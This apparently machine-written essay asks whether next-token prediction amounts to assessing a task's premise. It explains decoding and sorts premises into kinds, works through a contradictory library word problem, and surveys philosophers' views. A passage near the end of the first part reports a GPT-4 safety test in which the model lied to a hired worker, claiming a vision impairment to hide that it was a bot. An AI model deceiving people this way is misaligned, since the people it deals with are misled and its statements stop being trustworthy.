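# Does Predicting the Next Token Amount to Assessing Whether a Task's Premise Is Correct?

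## What a task premise is, and how a language model continues a text

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models and write their answers by choosing one of these at a time. People give them questions and tasks that rest on assumptions, some of which are false. The model sometimes points out a false assumption, but it often answers as if the assumption were true.

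Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how to describe cases where a language model points out that a task's premise is false. The model may never assess the premise, and may only continue the text the way similar texts usually continue. Or it may be impossible to continue a text well without some assessment. To evaluate either possibility, it helps to know how a model continues a text and what would count as assessing a premise.

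### How the continuation comes about

Language models process text as tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space, as Sebastian Raschka explains in his account of how these models learn, and the network handles each one as an ID number. In the older model GPT-2, for example, the word "induction" is number 14355. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and some current models have more than 200,000 (Pietsch 2026, *Words as Difference Makers*).

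The text that the model has before it at any moment is the context. For each context the network puts out a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which one writes as P(next token | context) and reads as "the probability of the next token given the context". Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, work through a small case. After the words "So long and thanks for", their imagined model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, with smaller shares for "your" and "that". Say the program picks "all". It adds that word to the context and runs the network again, and now "the" stands at 0.77. The chance of getting "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Longer continuations follow the same rule:

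P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ | context) = P(w₁ | context) × P(w₂ | context, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | context, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

A language model answers a question the same way. If the prompt is "Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'?" followed by a cue that an answer comes next, "Charles" should be a likely continuation. Once "Charles" is in the context, "Darwin" should be likely to follow.

The program still has to pick a token from the distribution. It can always take the most likely one, which engineers call greedy decoding, or it can sample, drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that "all" comes up about 44% of the time. Pietsch notes that the most human-like text results when the model sometimes takes a less probable token. Under sampling, the same question may get a different reply when asked again, so a screenshot of one exchange is weak evidence of how a model usually answers.

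"Next-token prediction" also names a training method, and the two uses are easy to confuse. In training, the program already has the whole text. A chunk of five tokens supplies four exercises: predict the second token from the first, the third from the first two, and so on. For each exercise, the program computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. In Raschka's figures, the loss is about 0.693 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.605 for a probability of 0.01. The program then adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes, to lower the average loss. The model's next input is always the true text, however bad its last guess was, a practice engineers call teacher forcing.

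During generation, the model's own earlier choices become its input, because there is no true text to use instead. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) defines training and generation separately, and they bear on the present question in different ways. The training objective scores a match with what somebody wrote. As Raschka points out, it supplies no direct label for whether what they wrote is true. If a page in the training text contains a confused question, predicting the reply that follows lowers the loss on that page, whether that reply goes along with the confusion or corrects it. The generation loop leaves open how the network arrives at its probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin treat the network as a black box at this stage, with tokens going in and a distribution coming out. The model produces an objection to a premise one token at a time, just as it produces an answer that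 ignores the problem, so the loop alone doesn't show whether the network assessed the premise.

Models also differ in their training. A base model has learned only to predict the next token of existing text. An assistant model is a base model that engineers have trained further, on examples and rewards, to answer and act for a user. A reasoning model is an assistant model that has learned to write out intermediate steps before it answers. All three generate text through the loop just described.

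### What a task takes for granted

A task premise is something that must be true for a task to make sense as given, whether or not anyone states it. Premises differ in where one would have to look to find out that they are false, which is a useful way to sort them.

Some are factual. "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" takes for granted that a linguist did. Linguists call a claim of this sort a presupposition: the speaker relies on it without asserting it. Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021), in *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, report that Google's search engine answered "Thomas Edison" in January 2021. Edison was no linguist, and their point is that any name at all would have endorsed the false presupposition. Particular words bring presuppositions with them. "Who" and "which" presuppose that somebody fits the description, and "discover" presupposes that there was something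 to discover, so "When did Marie Curie discover uranium?" goes wrong before anyone supplies a year. (Bing supplied 1896.)

People ask such questions in earnest. Kim and colleagues examined 100 questions that annotators had marked as unanswerable in a widely used research collection, and found that 30 were unanswerable because of a presupposition the researchers could not verify. One was about the stock symbol of Mars candy, a company with no publicly traded shares. Some of the 30 presuppositions may be true, because the researchers checked each question only against the one Wikipedia article that came with it. Recognizing a false factual premise requires some knowledge of the world.

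Other premises concern logical consistency. A task's conditions must be able to all be true at once. When they can't, a reader can find the contradiction by comparing lines of the text, without outside knowledge.

A third kind is an unstated assumption that some means will achieve the goal. For example, someone who wants to wash their car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Walking is offered as an option, but the car has to be at the car wash to be washed, which is so obvious that nobody writes it down. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test based on this condition. Nothing in the question is false and no two lines conflict, so a reader has to think about what the goal requires.

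Situational premises are about the circumstances in which the work takes place. Suppose engineers ask a model to break into a certain machine as a security exercise, and tell it that the test system has no connection to the internet. General knowledge and a close reading of the instructions won't show whether this is true. The evidence turns up during the work, for instance when a file arrives from an outside address that should have been unreachable.

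### The library problem

The consistency case is the easiest to work through in full. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark of deliberately flawed problems, illustrates it with a library of 50 books. Half of the books are in English, 10% are in German, and the rest are in Spanish. An added line then puts the German books at 20%. The problem is to find how many books are in Spanish.

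There are 25 English books. If 5 books are German, as first stated, then 50 − 25 − 5 = 20 are Spanish. If 10 are German, as stated later, then 15 are Spanish. The problem doesn't specify which figure to use. The later line might be a correction or a slip, and one could argue for the earlier figure because "all others" comes straight after it. These are guesses about what the author meant, and we can't settle them by arithmetic.

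One of the two responses in the illustration works through the steps and gives 20 without mentioning the contradiction. The other points out the contradiction, states that it will use the later figure, and gives 15. The final number doesn't show whether the model detected the contradiction, because a response could also reach 15 by using whichever German percentage came last, without mentioning the conflict. Every line of that response would be correct arithmetic, and it would read well.

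The responses differ in whether they contain premise critique, which means pointing out, in the answer, a specific flaw in what the task takes for granted. The response that flags the contradiction and then answers 15 anyway counts as premise critique under Li and colleagues' definition, because it identifies and explains the flaw.

Suppose that, right after the question, a model gives high probability to an opening like "Let's solve this" and low probability to one like "There appears to be", and the program draws the first. A few lines later the context contains "German: 5 books", and 20 is now by far the most likely ending. An objection remains possible at every step, but the text written so far increasingly resembles texts that don't contain one.

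### What "assessing" can mean

In the behavioural sense, a model assesses a premise if its responses reliably differ depending on whether the premise holds. A single objection to the library problem doesn't show this, because a model that objected to every word problem would object to this one too. Li and colleagues use a suitable measure in the car wash study. They take how often a model gives a certain response when a condition applies and subtract how often it gives that response when the condition has been removed. A model that discriminates perfectly scores 1, and a model that responds the same way regardless scores 0. If a model objects in 90% of runs on the flawed library problem and 5% of runs on a sound version, it scores 0.85. If it objects in 90% of runs on both, it scores 0, and its objections to the sound version are false alarms.

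The sound version needs some thought. If one just deletes the last line, a model might be responding to the presence of an extra line and not to the clash. Four versions take care of that:

| German books, first mention | German books, later line | Can both hold? | Spanish books |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | yes | 20 |
| 20% | 20% | yes | 15 |
| 10% | 20% | no | 20 or 15 |
| 20% | 10% | no | 15 or 20 |

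Each percentage appears in each position once in a sound problem and once in a flawed one, so only the relation between the two lines reveals the flaw. A model that objects to the lower two rows and simply answers the upper two is assessing consistency in the behavioural sense. This behaviour does not show how the model does so, and Li and colleagues say the same of their own results.

The functional sense requires an internal state that varies with whether the premise holds and that causes the difference in response. As a network processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect a property of the text from them. For the library problem, a probe would have to distinguish the sound versions from the flawed ones before the model has written a word. Even if it could, the state it detects might have no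 effect on the response. To test for an effect, researchers can overwrite the state with its value from a sound version while the model works on a flawed one, and see whether the model then answers "20" without objecting. If the response doesn't change, the probe found a record of the clash that the response doesn't depend on.

The reason-giving sense, the most demanding, requires a system to hold the premise to a standard of truth and to revise its verdict when someone gives it reasons. Suppose the model has replied that the two German figures can't both be right. If the user explains that the later line describes a different library across the road and got into the problem by mistake, the model should withdraw the objection and answer 20. If the user only insists that the question is fine and asks the model to continue, the model should keep its objection, because the user has given no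 reason to drop it. A model fails if it withdraws the objection in both cases or in neither, even if its first reply was good. It is disputed whether passing this test is enough, or whether holding a premise to a standard of truth requires something that no conversation could show.

### Wording and situation

A system could pass all four versions in the table by checking whether the two percentages next to the word "German" have the same digits, without considering the books at all. Giving the later amount as a number of books prevents this. "Five of the books are in German" agrees with 10% of 50, though the figures look different. "Ten of the books are in German" conflicts with it, though the figure 10 appears both times. A system that keeps track of the library would get both cases right, whereas matching digits would give the wrong answer each time.

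The second person has what psychologists who study reading call a situation model. Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch introduced the concept in a 1983 book. In a passage that Morton Ann Gernsbacher quotes, they describe it as the "cognitive representation of the events, actions, persons, and in general the situation" that a text is about. Kintsch's theory of comprehension, as Graesser and Zwaan describe it, distinguishes the situation model from the reader's memory of the exact wording, which usually fades after a clause or so, and from the reader's stripped-down record of the statements the text makes.

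Zwaan and Radvansky (1998), in *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory*, describe a 1972 experiment in which John Bransford and his colleagues found that listeners remembered the scene a sentence described rather than its exact wording. Some listeners heard that three turtles rested on a floating log and a fish swam beneath them. In a later test, they frequently mistook a sentence in which the fish swam beneath "it", the log, for the one they had heard. Others heard that the turtles rested beside the log, and they rarely made this mistake. The wording changed from "them" to "it" in both cases, but the scene changed only in the second, because a fish beneath turtles on a log is also beneath the log, while a fish beneath turtles beside a log is not.

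The sentences of a text can also be linked by their wording without together describing a situation. Zwaan and Radvansky borrow an example in which two Danish fishmongers get into a fight, one of them has a cousin in prison, he also has a wife who has lost her bathing cap, and her car is double-parked. Each sentence refers to someone from the one before, but the passage as a whole isn't about anything.

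A pattern in the wording, by contrast, can be enough to continue a text. If a context holds six solved problems that each end in a bare number, the seventh is likely to end in one too. A model can continue this kind of regularity, called an in-context pattern, without being told to. People also rely on patterns in wording. Hegarty et al. (1995) proposed in *Comprehension of Arithmetic Word-Problems* that unsuccessful solvers base their plan on the numbers and keywords they pick out, while successful solvers construct a model of the situation. *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems* cites results suggesting that even experienced pupils solve typical one-step problems by applying a familiar scheme, without fully understanding what the problem describes. Someone working that way could write "20" under the library problem without stopping to question it.

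A situation model doesn't guarantee that a reader will notice the contradiction, either. A reader who takes the later line as new information about the library will update the number of German books from 5 to 10, form a coherent picture, and answer 15 without objecting.

Opinions on what language models do with a premise fall into three broad groups. The first holds that a system that produces probable continuations only ever continues its context, and that its objections to false premises are also continuations. The second holds that people write text about a world, so predicting that text well forces a model to represent the world, including whether a premise holds in it. In Pietsch's summary, Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that next-word prediction drives a model to build an internal "world model". The third holds that the answer depends on which system is meant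 (base, assistant or reasoning model) and on what "assess" means.

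## The view that continuing a text is not assessing it

People who hold that a language model only ever continues its context don't deny that it sometimes objects to a false premise. A chatbot may well reply that Edison was no linguist. Their claim is about how the reply comes about, and one can set it out as an argument:

1. To produce a token, a language model has only the context and the parameters that training left it with.
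2. From these it computes which tokens are likely to follow such a context.
3. What is likely to follow a context is a fact about text: about what people have written and, after further training, about what human raters have preferred.
4. Whether a task's premise is true is a fact about something else, such as who invented the lightbulb.
5. A complete answer comes from repeating this computation, once per token.

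Therefore, no step in producing an answer asks whether the premise is true, and that includes the steps that produce a denial of it.

The argument explains both good and bad replies by what writers have usually done with similar questions, so no reply from a model could count against it. Its strength depends only on whether it describes the mechanism correctly and whether the conclusion follows.

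Line 4 fits some premises better than others. In the library problem, a reader can tell from the text alone that the two percentages for German books conflict, so a fact about the text is also the fact about the premise. The argument is stronger for premises about lightbulbs, or about whether a test machine has an internet connection.

The five lines also aren't enough to establish the conclusion, because they don't specify how the network computes its probabilities. If predicting what follows the library problem requires comparing the two percentages, then some step in the computation checks the premise, even though the output is only a set of probabilities. Critics call the inference from "it computes probabilities" to "it does nothing else" the redescription fallacy. Several philosophers and linguists have offered arguments that might justify that inference.

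### What one asks a bare model

Shanahan (2022) argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* that when we prompt a model with "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and it responds "Neil Armstrong", we have really asked which words are most likely to come next, given the statistics of the huge public body of English text, not who walked on the Moon. The same goes for "Twinkle twinkle", which gets "little star", and for a prompt about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring's destruction, which gets "the Shire". To a reader, "Neil Armstrong" is about a real event, "the Shire" is about an invented place, and "little star" is just how the rhyme goes, but the model does the same thing in all three cases.

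One could add a prompt with a false premise to his list, such as "The linguist who invented the lightbulb was". On this reading, giving that prompt means asking which words are likely to follow it, and a name is a good answer to that question.

Shanahan then imagines Alice asking her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and later asking BOT, a question-answering program built on a language model. Both answer Burundi. Bob understands that Alice wants to know something, and he could check a map, ask somebody or argue the point. BOT can do none of this. The program has to put Alice's question after a short script in which a knowledgeable AI replies to a user, because the model is more likely to continue that format with an answer.

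Shanahan thinks it is a category mistake to equate knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. If they were the same, knowing that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" would amount to knowing that twinkle twinkle little, which makes no sense. He allows that a model contains knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does, but nobody thinks Wikipedia believes anything about Burundi. For Shanahan, belief requires the ability to update in light of evidence from the world.

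He also makes a stronger claim, that the model's internal mechanisms "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth or otherwise" of what it predicts. If that were right, it would rule out assessing in the functional sense as well. His reason is that the model has no external reality to measure its words against. This shows that a bare model can't go and find out whether a premise holds, which counts against saying that it assesses the premise in the reason-giving sense, but some internal state could still vary with whether the premise holds. An encyclopedia can't check facts either, yet the entries in a well-edited one vary with the facts because its editors checked them. Experiments are needed to find out whether a network has such a state and uses it.

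Shanahan himself leaves this open for logic. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, whatever those words mean, so lack of contact with the world is no objection to calling the inference reasoning. He asks instead for grounds to trust it. We can trust a theorem prover because its computation has the same structure as the logic. To trust a pure language model as fully, we would have to examine its internals and find a mechanism that also has this structure. For the library problem, this requirement is close to the functional test.

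On his account, further training changes less than one might expect. He invents a divisive politician, Boris Frump, whom a base model is equally likely to compliment or insult. After training on human ratings, the model might instead call him "a well-known politician". We are then asking the model which words are likely to come next and would also please users and raters. The same description fits an assistant model that corrects false premises because raters liked corrections.

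In a short follow-up, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejects the reading of his paper on which chatbots are *just* next-token predictors and therefore can't have beliefs. He regrets writing that many tasks can be "reduced to" next-token prediction and now prefers "cast as". When he denies that language models literally have beliefs, he means that it isn't always appropriate to use the word for a model where we would use it for a person. This is a point about usage, in the spirit of the later Wittgenstein, and he disclaims any theory of what belief ultimately is. So Shanahan supports caution about using "assess" without qualification, with the degree of caution depending on the system, but he doesn't support the numbered conclusion.

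### The octopus, the parrot and the room

Another argument is that a model can't assess a premise because it has no access to the premise's meaning. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between those forms and the communicative intents people use them to convey. On their account, understanding an expression means recovering the intent from the form, and intents are about things outside language. They argue that a system that learns only from form has nothing from which to learn this relation.

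They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies very well. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. O handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks about B's experiences with it, O can pass as B by replying "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that about similar messages. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, but O has no idea what to suggest.

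The same difference appears when a question has a false premise. Suppose A asks whether the blue rope held, and B has no blue rope. B can look around and object, but O can only rely on how B has replied to similar messages.

The best-known replies deny that text is only form. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, two philosophers who ultimately side against the models, describe two such replies. Piantadosi and Hill hold that a word gets its meaning at least partly from its relations to other concepts, and a model can learn such relations from text. Mandelkern and Linzen hold that a word's history of use determines what it refers to. Someone whose only belief about the mathematician Peano is a mistake she read on a web page still refers to Peano when she repeats it. The words in a model's training text also have such histories.

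Bender and Koller's prediction has also held up less well than their definition. When they gave GPT-2 the bear emergency, it continued with "You're not going to get away with this!" Present-day chatbots readily offer advice about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller had insisted that the amount of text makes no difference to their principle, so they could answer that useful advice still isn't understanding. But then the octopus's failure no longer shows what a system without meaning can't do.

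Their argument covers less than its reputation suggests. They define a "language model" as a system that learns only by predicting strings, and they exempt systems that learn from data in which people have marked how one text bears on another, for instance whether a statement follows from a passage. Ratings of answers as correct or misleading are arguably such data, so only base models clearly fall within the argument. It rules out a base model grasping what a premise is about, which assessment in the reason-giving sense requires. But a base model could still use form alone to respond in reliably different ways to sound and flawed problems.

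Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues coined the slogan for this charge a year later in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. A stochastic parrot strings words together according to how they tend to combine, without reference to meaning, and the reader supplies the meaning. Even Shanahan rejects the word "parrot" if it suggests repeating stored phrases. He gives the example of "brink, brank, brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy, spluffy", followed by "crick, crack", where the likely continuation is "cruck". A model couldn't solve problems it has never seen by cutting and pasting from its training text.

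The more serious part of the charge is that readers only imagine the meaning in a model's text. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reply with an example. A doctor whose watch shows four o'clock points at Room 9 and tells a nurse that the patient should have her medication in two hours. He means Mary, at six. But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and the watch stopped an hour ago, so a nurse who medicates Jane at seven can fairly claim to have followed the instructions. The doctor's words meant something other than what he had in mind, and it would be bizarre to call that meaning an illusion. Stone and Stojnić add that words can be meaningful even if whatever produced them understands nothing. So their reply supports the view that a model's objection has meaning, but it doesn't show that the model assessed anything.

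Both arguments descend from John Searle's 1980 Chinese Room thought experiment. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses rule books to answer questions written in Chinese. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet the person doesn't understand a word, and Searle concludes that following formal rules isn't enough for understanding. The standard objection, called the systems reply, is that the person is only one part of the room, and the room as a whole might understand. Searle answered that the person could memorize the books and do everything in their head, and there would still be no understanding. His critics replied that the person would then be running a second system whose understanding isn't their own.

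Whoever is right, Searle assumes from the start that the room replies as a native speaker would, so if a native speaker would object to the library problem, the room would too. The person inside might even follow rules for comparing percentages, noting a clash on a slip of paper and using the slip to choose a reply. That would be assessing in the functional sense. Searle argues that the room lacks understanding, so he can rule out only the reason-giving sense, and only if holding a premise to a standard of truth requires understanding it.

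### Whether a chatbot has a speaker's reasons

A person who tells you that your question rests on a mistake usually wants to help you avoid it. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, asks whether anything similar could be true of a chatbot. He deliberately uses the theory of mind most favourable to the chatbot, Daniel Dennett's, on which a system has a belief if ascribing the belief is what lets us predict its behaviour.

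Frankish questioned ChatGPT 3.5 about the novelist Balzac's wedding. According to its replies, Balzac married in Berdychiv and was not in Rome that day, his bride was in Berdychiv too, and a fan called Sally who wants to see where her favourite author married should go there. In another trial, the answer was Paris. Someone who assumed that the model believed Balzac married in Berdychiv could have predicted roughly what the first set of replies would be. Frankish therefore attributes millions of beliefs to chatbots.

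Frankish denies that language models have the desires that go with speaking. People inform and warn each other because they have needs and depend on cooperation, whereas a language model has no needs that informing anybody would serve. The only desire he finds reason to ascribe to a model is a desire to play what he calls the chat game, in the same thin sense that a chess computer wants to play chess. In this game, a single player produces replies that would count as cooperative by human standards, meaning informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Frankish also considers whether the model is playing a next-word-prediction game. He thinks this view would probably be less useful for predicting its replies, because one would have to ascribe very detailed beliefs about word sequences and would gain little over knowing what engineers designed the model to do.

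Suppose someone asks in which year Balzac married in Rome, and the model replies that he married in Berdychiv. On Frankish's account, the model gives this answer because it believes it is true and believes that giving it is a good move. It isn't correcting the user. This is assessing in the behavioural sense, and the account doesn't cover internal states because they are outside the scope of Dennett's theory.

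The reason-giving sense fits chatbots less well. If I accept that I should avoid monosodium glutamate and that certain crackers contain it, I put the crackers back. Frankish thinks people commit themselves to sentences in this way and then act on them. A chatbot's verdict on a premise leads only to more sentences, so it has no practical consequences for the model. It doesn't follow that the model would give up the verdict without a reason. That is an empirical question about how models behave under pressure.

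### Whether the objection means anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that language models' outputs have no meaning, which is the broadest claim in this group. They hold that what words mean on a given occasion depends partly on the speaker's intentions, and that language models have no suitable intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main evidence for the role of intentions is ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in the window, takes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is actually a sports bat. They expect most people to judge that she said something false, even though her sentence is true if "bat" means the sports equipment. If a chatbot outputs the same sentence, they think there is no fact about which kind of bat it means. On their view, readers supply an "ersatz meaning" by pretending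 that a competent speaker wrote the sentence, which is often a good way to learn things. Readers would do the same with an ant's trail in the sand that happened to spell out a sentence.

The judgment about Sita is in tension with the one about the doctor and the nurse, and philosophers of language have not settled which kind of case should guide the theory. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) identifies plausible theories of meaning on which a model's outputs are meaningful even if it has no communicative intentions. Stone and Stojnić also point out that critics can call a chatbot's statements false only if those statements mean something. One example is ChatGPT's response to the writer Amanda Guinzburg, who asked it to help choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised pieces it hadn't retrieved and quoted lines she hadn't written. By the same reasoning,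 if "Thomas Edison" means nothing as an answer, it doesn't endorse the presupposition that Edison was a linguist.

If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a model that outputs "These two figures conflict" has made no claim, so it has nothing to defend or withdraw and cannot be assessing the premise in the reason-giving sense. It can still be assessing the premise in the behavioural sense, because we can count which strings follow sound problems and which follow flawed ones without interpreting the strings.

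Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that nothing in the model could settle whether "bat" refers to an animal or to cricket equipment, because the letters go into the network as the same vector, or list of numbers, in both cases. The vector is the same at the start, but as Stone and Stojnić describe, the network then recomputes each token's vector from the words around it, so "racket" near "tennis" gets different numbers from "racket" near "noise". Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that different numbers are still only numbers, but the functional sense requires only a state that varies in the right way and makes a difference.

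One of their thought experiments is harder to dismiss. In it, a community speaks English*, a language with the same sentences as English, in the same frequencies, but with quite different meanings. A model trained on the community's texts would learn the same parameters as one trained on English and give the same outputs. Applied to truth, this implies that a model trained on the same text would accept the same premise even if the facts made it false. But someone who knows about Edison only from books is in the same position, and would believe he was a linguist if they had read it in every book. The difference is that a person can look beyond the books, which was Shanahan's point.

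### Whether "reasoning" is the right word

In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) argues that it is misleading to call it reasoning when a reasoning model writes a step such as "wait, these percentages conflict", even though the step looks like an assessment. Standard definitions describe reasoning as thinking about something in a logical, systematic way. Højer describes a language model as a Markov kernel, κ(· | x), which means that after training, the next-token probabilities depend only on the context x. Training doesn't require these probabilities to respect logic, so any logical consistency is a regularity the model learned from its data.

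Højer proposes two measures of how far such a regularity goes. One takes a change to the context, t(x), that preserves its logic, and asks how far the predictions move:

distance between κ(· | x) and κ(· | t(x)) ≤ ε

The distance between the two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of tokens. If replacing "10% of the books" with "5 of the books" in the library problem lowered the total probability of tokens that open an objection from 0.6 to 0.2, ε would be at least 0.4, and the model's output would depend on the wording. The other measure is whether a conclusion y that follows from x by a logical rule gets a probability of at least 1 − δ. But if a model always concludes that 20 books are Spanish and words this in two equally likely ways, each wording gets 0.5, so δ is at least 0.5 even though the model is never wrong. Adding the probabilities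 of the wordings would fix this, but someone would have to decide which wordings mean the same thing.

He reports no measurements and only proposes experiments on small models with artificial data. He cites a finding by Stechly and colleagues that written steps can improve performance on certain tasks even when the steps make no sense. This finding is a good reason not to take a written "wait, these conflict" as proof that the model's answer depends on noticing the conflict.

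The Markov description rules out very little. GPT-2 takes in at most 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, so there are about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ possible full-length contexts. No training text could cover more than a tiny fraction of them, and no network could store them all in a table. The model therefore has to compute its probabilities, and the Markov description doesn't specify how. A model with very small ε and δ would be excellent at assessing consistency in the behavioural sense and would still be a Markov kernel.

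Højer finds a guarantee missing, but people lack one too. He cites Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman for the principle that a rational decision-maker's choices shouldn't depend on irrelevant differences in description. Their experiments showed that people's choices do depend on such differences, for instance when the same outcome is described as lives saved or as lives lost.

### Systems that can look things up

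Many assistant models now search the web, open files and run programs, and the results are added to their context. The model still has only its context, as in line 1 of the argument, but part of that context now depends on the state of the world. For example, if a task mentions a file that doesn't exist, trying to open it can produce an error that contradicts the task.

Shanahan softens his position accordingly. His example of the ordinary use of "belief" is a pot that may or may not be full of water. Somebody goes over, looks in, and changes what they say. A simple chatbot can't do this. In the 2024 note he describes a progression of systems, from the bare model through chatbots to ones that take in images, retrieve web pages or run code, and finally ones that control a robot. He sees less need for caution in speaking of belief with each step, but he doesn't think the need disappears. In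 the 2022 paper he warns that a system that describes pictures may produce "dog" because of a kennel in the background. He also stresses that any belief would belong to the whole system, since the model inside it still only predicts sequences.

Bender and Koller allow a similar exception. They concede that a suitably equipped learner can partly learn what programs mean from code that comes with tests pairing inputs with expected outputs. Engineers give a model this kind of signal when they run its programs and reward it for those that pass, so strictly speaking Bender and Koller's argument no longer covers a model trained this way.

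Searle wouldn't be persuaded, because when critics proposed putting his Chinese room inside a robot with a camera, he answered that the camera would only send in more symbols. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply similarly, since they think a network has no way to encode whether its vectors stand for words, amino acids or a fish's brain activity. Stone and Stojnić think the outputs are meaningful, but they don't believe that retrieval or written-out steps give a model communicative intentions, because the system still selects text by the same learned preferences.

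Tool use challenges Frankish's argument more than the others. He says we credit people with more than a desire to chat because their talk is tied to everything else they do. The chat game contains only moves in language, but a system that objects to an instruction and then declines to delete the files has made a move outside it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) discusses an early case from OpenAI's safety tests of GPT-4. The model had access to a site where people do small jobs for pay, and it asked a worker to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out bots. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. In a written monologue that the testers had prompted, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was, and it then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The testers had supplied the goal, so this is little evidence that the model had a need of its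 own. Still, the false statement served a purpose beyond the conversation, and if the model had wanted to be a truthful conversation partner, we would expect a different reply.

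## The view that predicting text well requires assessing it

In reply to the last section's argument, this view holds that what is likely to follow a context is connected to whether its premise is true, because people write the text. A newspaper columnist who gets the question about the linguist and the lightbulb may well point out that Edison was not a linguist, but will just give the year if asked when Edison was born. Whether a correction comes next therefore depends partly on whether the premise is true, so a program that predicts corrections well has to pick up on whatever the columnist was responding to.

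### The last page of a detective novel

Ilya Sutskever gave the best-known version of this argument in March 2023, in a conversation with NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang. In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he asks Huang to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and many clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everybody to reveal who committed the crime and says that the person's name is... A predictor can infer from the grammar that a name comes next, and the cast of characters narrows it to perhaps a dozen. To do much better, it seems, the predictor has to use the clues. Sutskever concludes that the better a network predicts the next word, the more it understands the text.

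Ilya Sutskever calls text "a projection of the world" and thinks that a network can't compress it very well without representing the process that produced it. In Patel's podcast interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he says that predicting well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He includes people's thoughts and feelings in that reality, since these shape what they write.

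He also gives Huang an example from OpenAI's early work. Researchers trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found a single unit that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Unhappy customers choose different words from happy ones, so estimating the customer's mood lowers the loss. But mood affects the wording of most sentences in a review, whereas a false premise may affect only one sentence of a reply.

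Williamson (2026) gives a mathematician's version of this argument in *AI and humanity's long conversation*. He first hides a word near the opening of a 1909 book about algebra, where a reader can only make reasonable guesses. Most people picture next-token prediction this way. He then hides a symbol in a proof from Robin Hartshorne's graduate textbook *Algebraic Geometry*. A mathematician can tell from the style that the symbol stands for a point, but can't tell from the paragraph alone which one. Someone who knows some geometry and has read the previous page can be nearly certain. Williamson concludes that a system that is very good at next-token prediction "necessarily has some sort of understanding".

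If Hartshorne had made a mistake at that spot, though, the best prediction would have been that mistake. Tracking the truth helps predict a text only to the extent that its writer also tracked it.

### The premise as a hidden variable

The argument also has a mathematical form. Let z stand for whether the premise is false, something the context doesn't state. A given continuation can follow either with the premise false or with the premise true, and each case has a probability:

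P(next, z | context) = P(z | context) × P(next | z, context)

Adding up the two cases gives the probability of the continuation:

P(next | context) = Σ_z P(z | context) × P(next | z, context)

The first factor is an assessment of the premise, namely the probability that it is false given everything so far. The second describes how writers continue such a context when the premise is false and when it is true.

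Some invented numbers show how the factors combine. Suppose the context makes it 90% probable that the premise is false. Writers on a trivia page correct a false premise 10% of the time, writers of a fact-checking column correct one 80% of the time, and both mistakenly object to a true premise 1% of the time. The probability that a correction comes next is then:

- on the trivia page, 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.091
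- in the column, 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.721

The assessment is the same in both places, but a program that always picks the more likely continuation would object to the false premise in the column and answer without comment on the trivia page. So an answer that ignores a false premise doesn't show that the model failed to assess it.

One cannot infer the assessment from the output in the other direction either. The table also includes a question whose premise has only a 10% probability of being false.

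| Probability of a correction | Premise 90% likely to be false | Premise 10% likely to be false | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia page | 0.091 | 0.019 | 0.072 |
| Fact-checking column | 0.721 | 0.089 | 0.632 |

A correction is about as likely for a dubious premise on the trivia page as for a probably sound premise in the column. The table's last column resembles the behavioural measure of assessing. An experimenter who tested this predictor only on trivia pages would find a difference of 0.072 and might conclude that it hardly distinguishes sound premises from flawed ones.

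The estimate can also change while the model writes, because each new token joins the context. Suppose the premise again starts out 90% likely to be false, and the reply opens by going along with the question. On the trivia page, that probability only falls to 89%, because writers there usually go along even with false premises. In the column, it falls to about 65%, because a fact-checker would probably have objected to a false premise by now. This inference is sound if a person wrote the text. If the model generated it, the opening may just be an unlucky random sample, which is no evidence about the premise.

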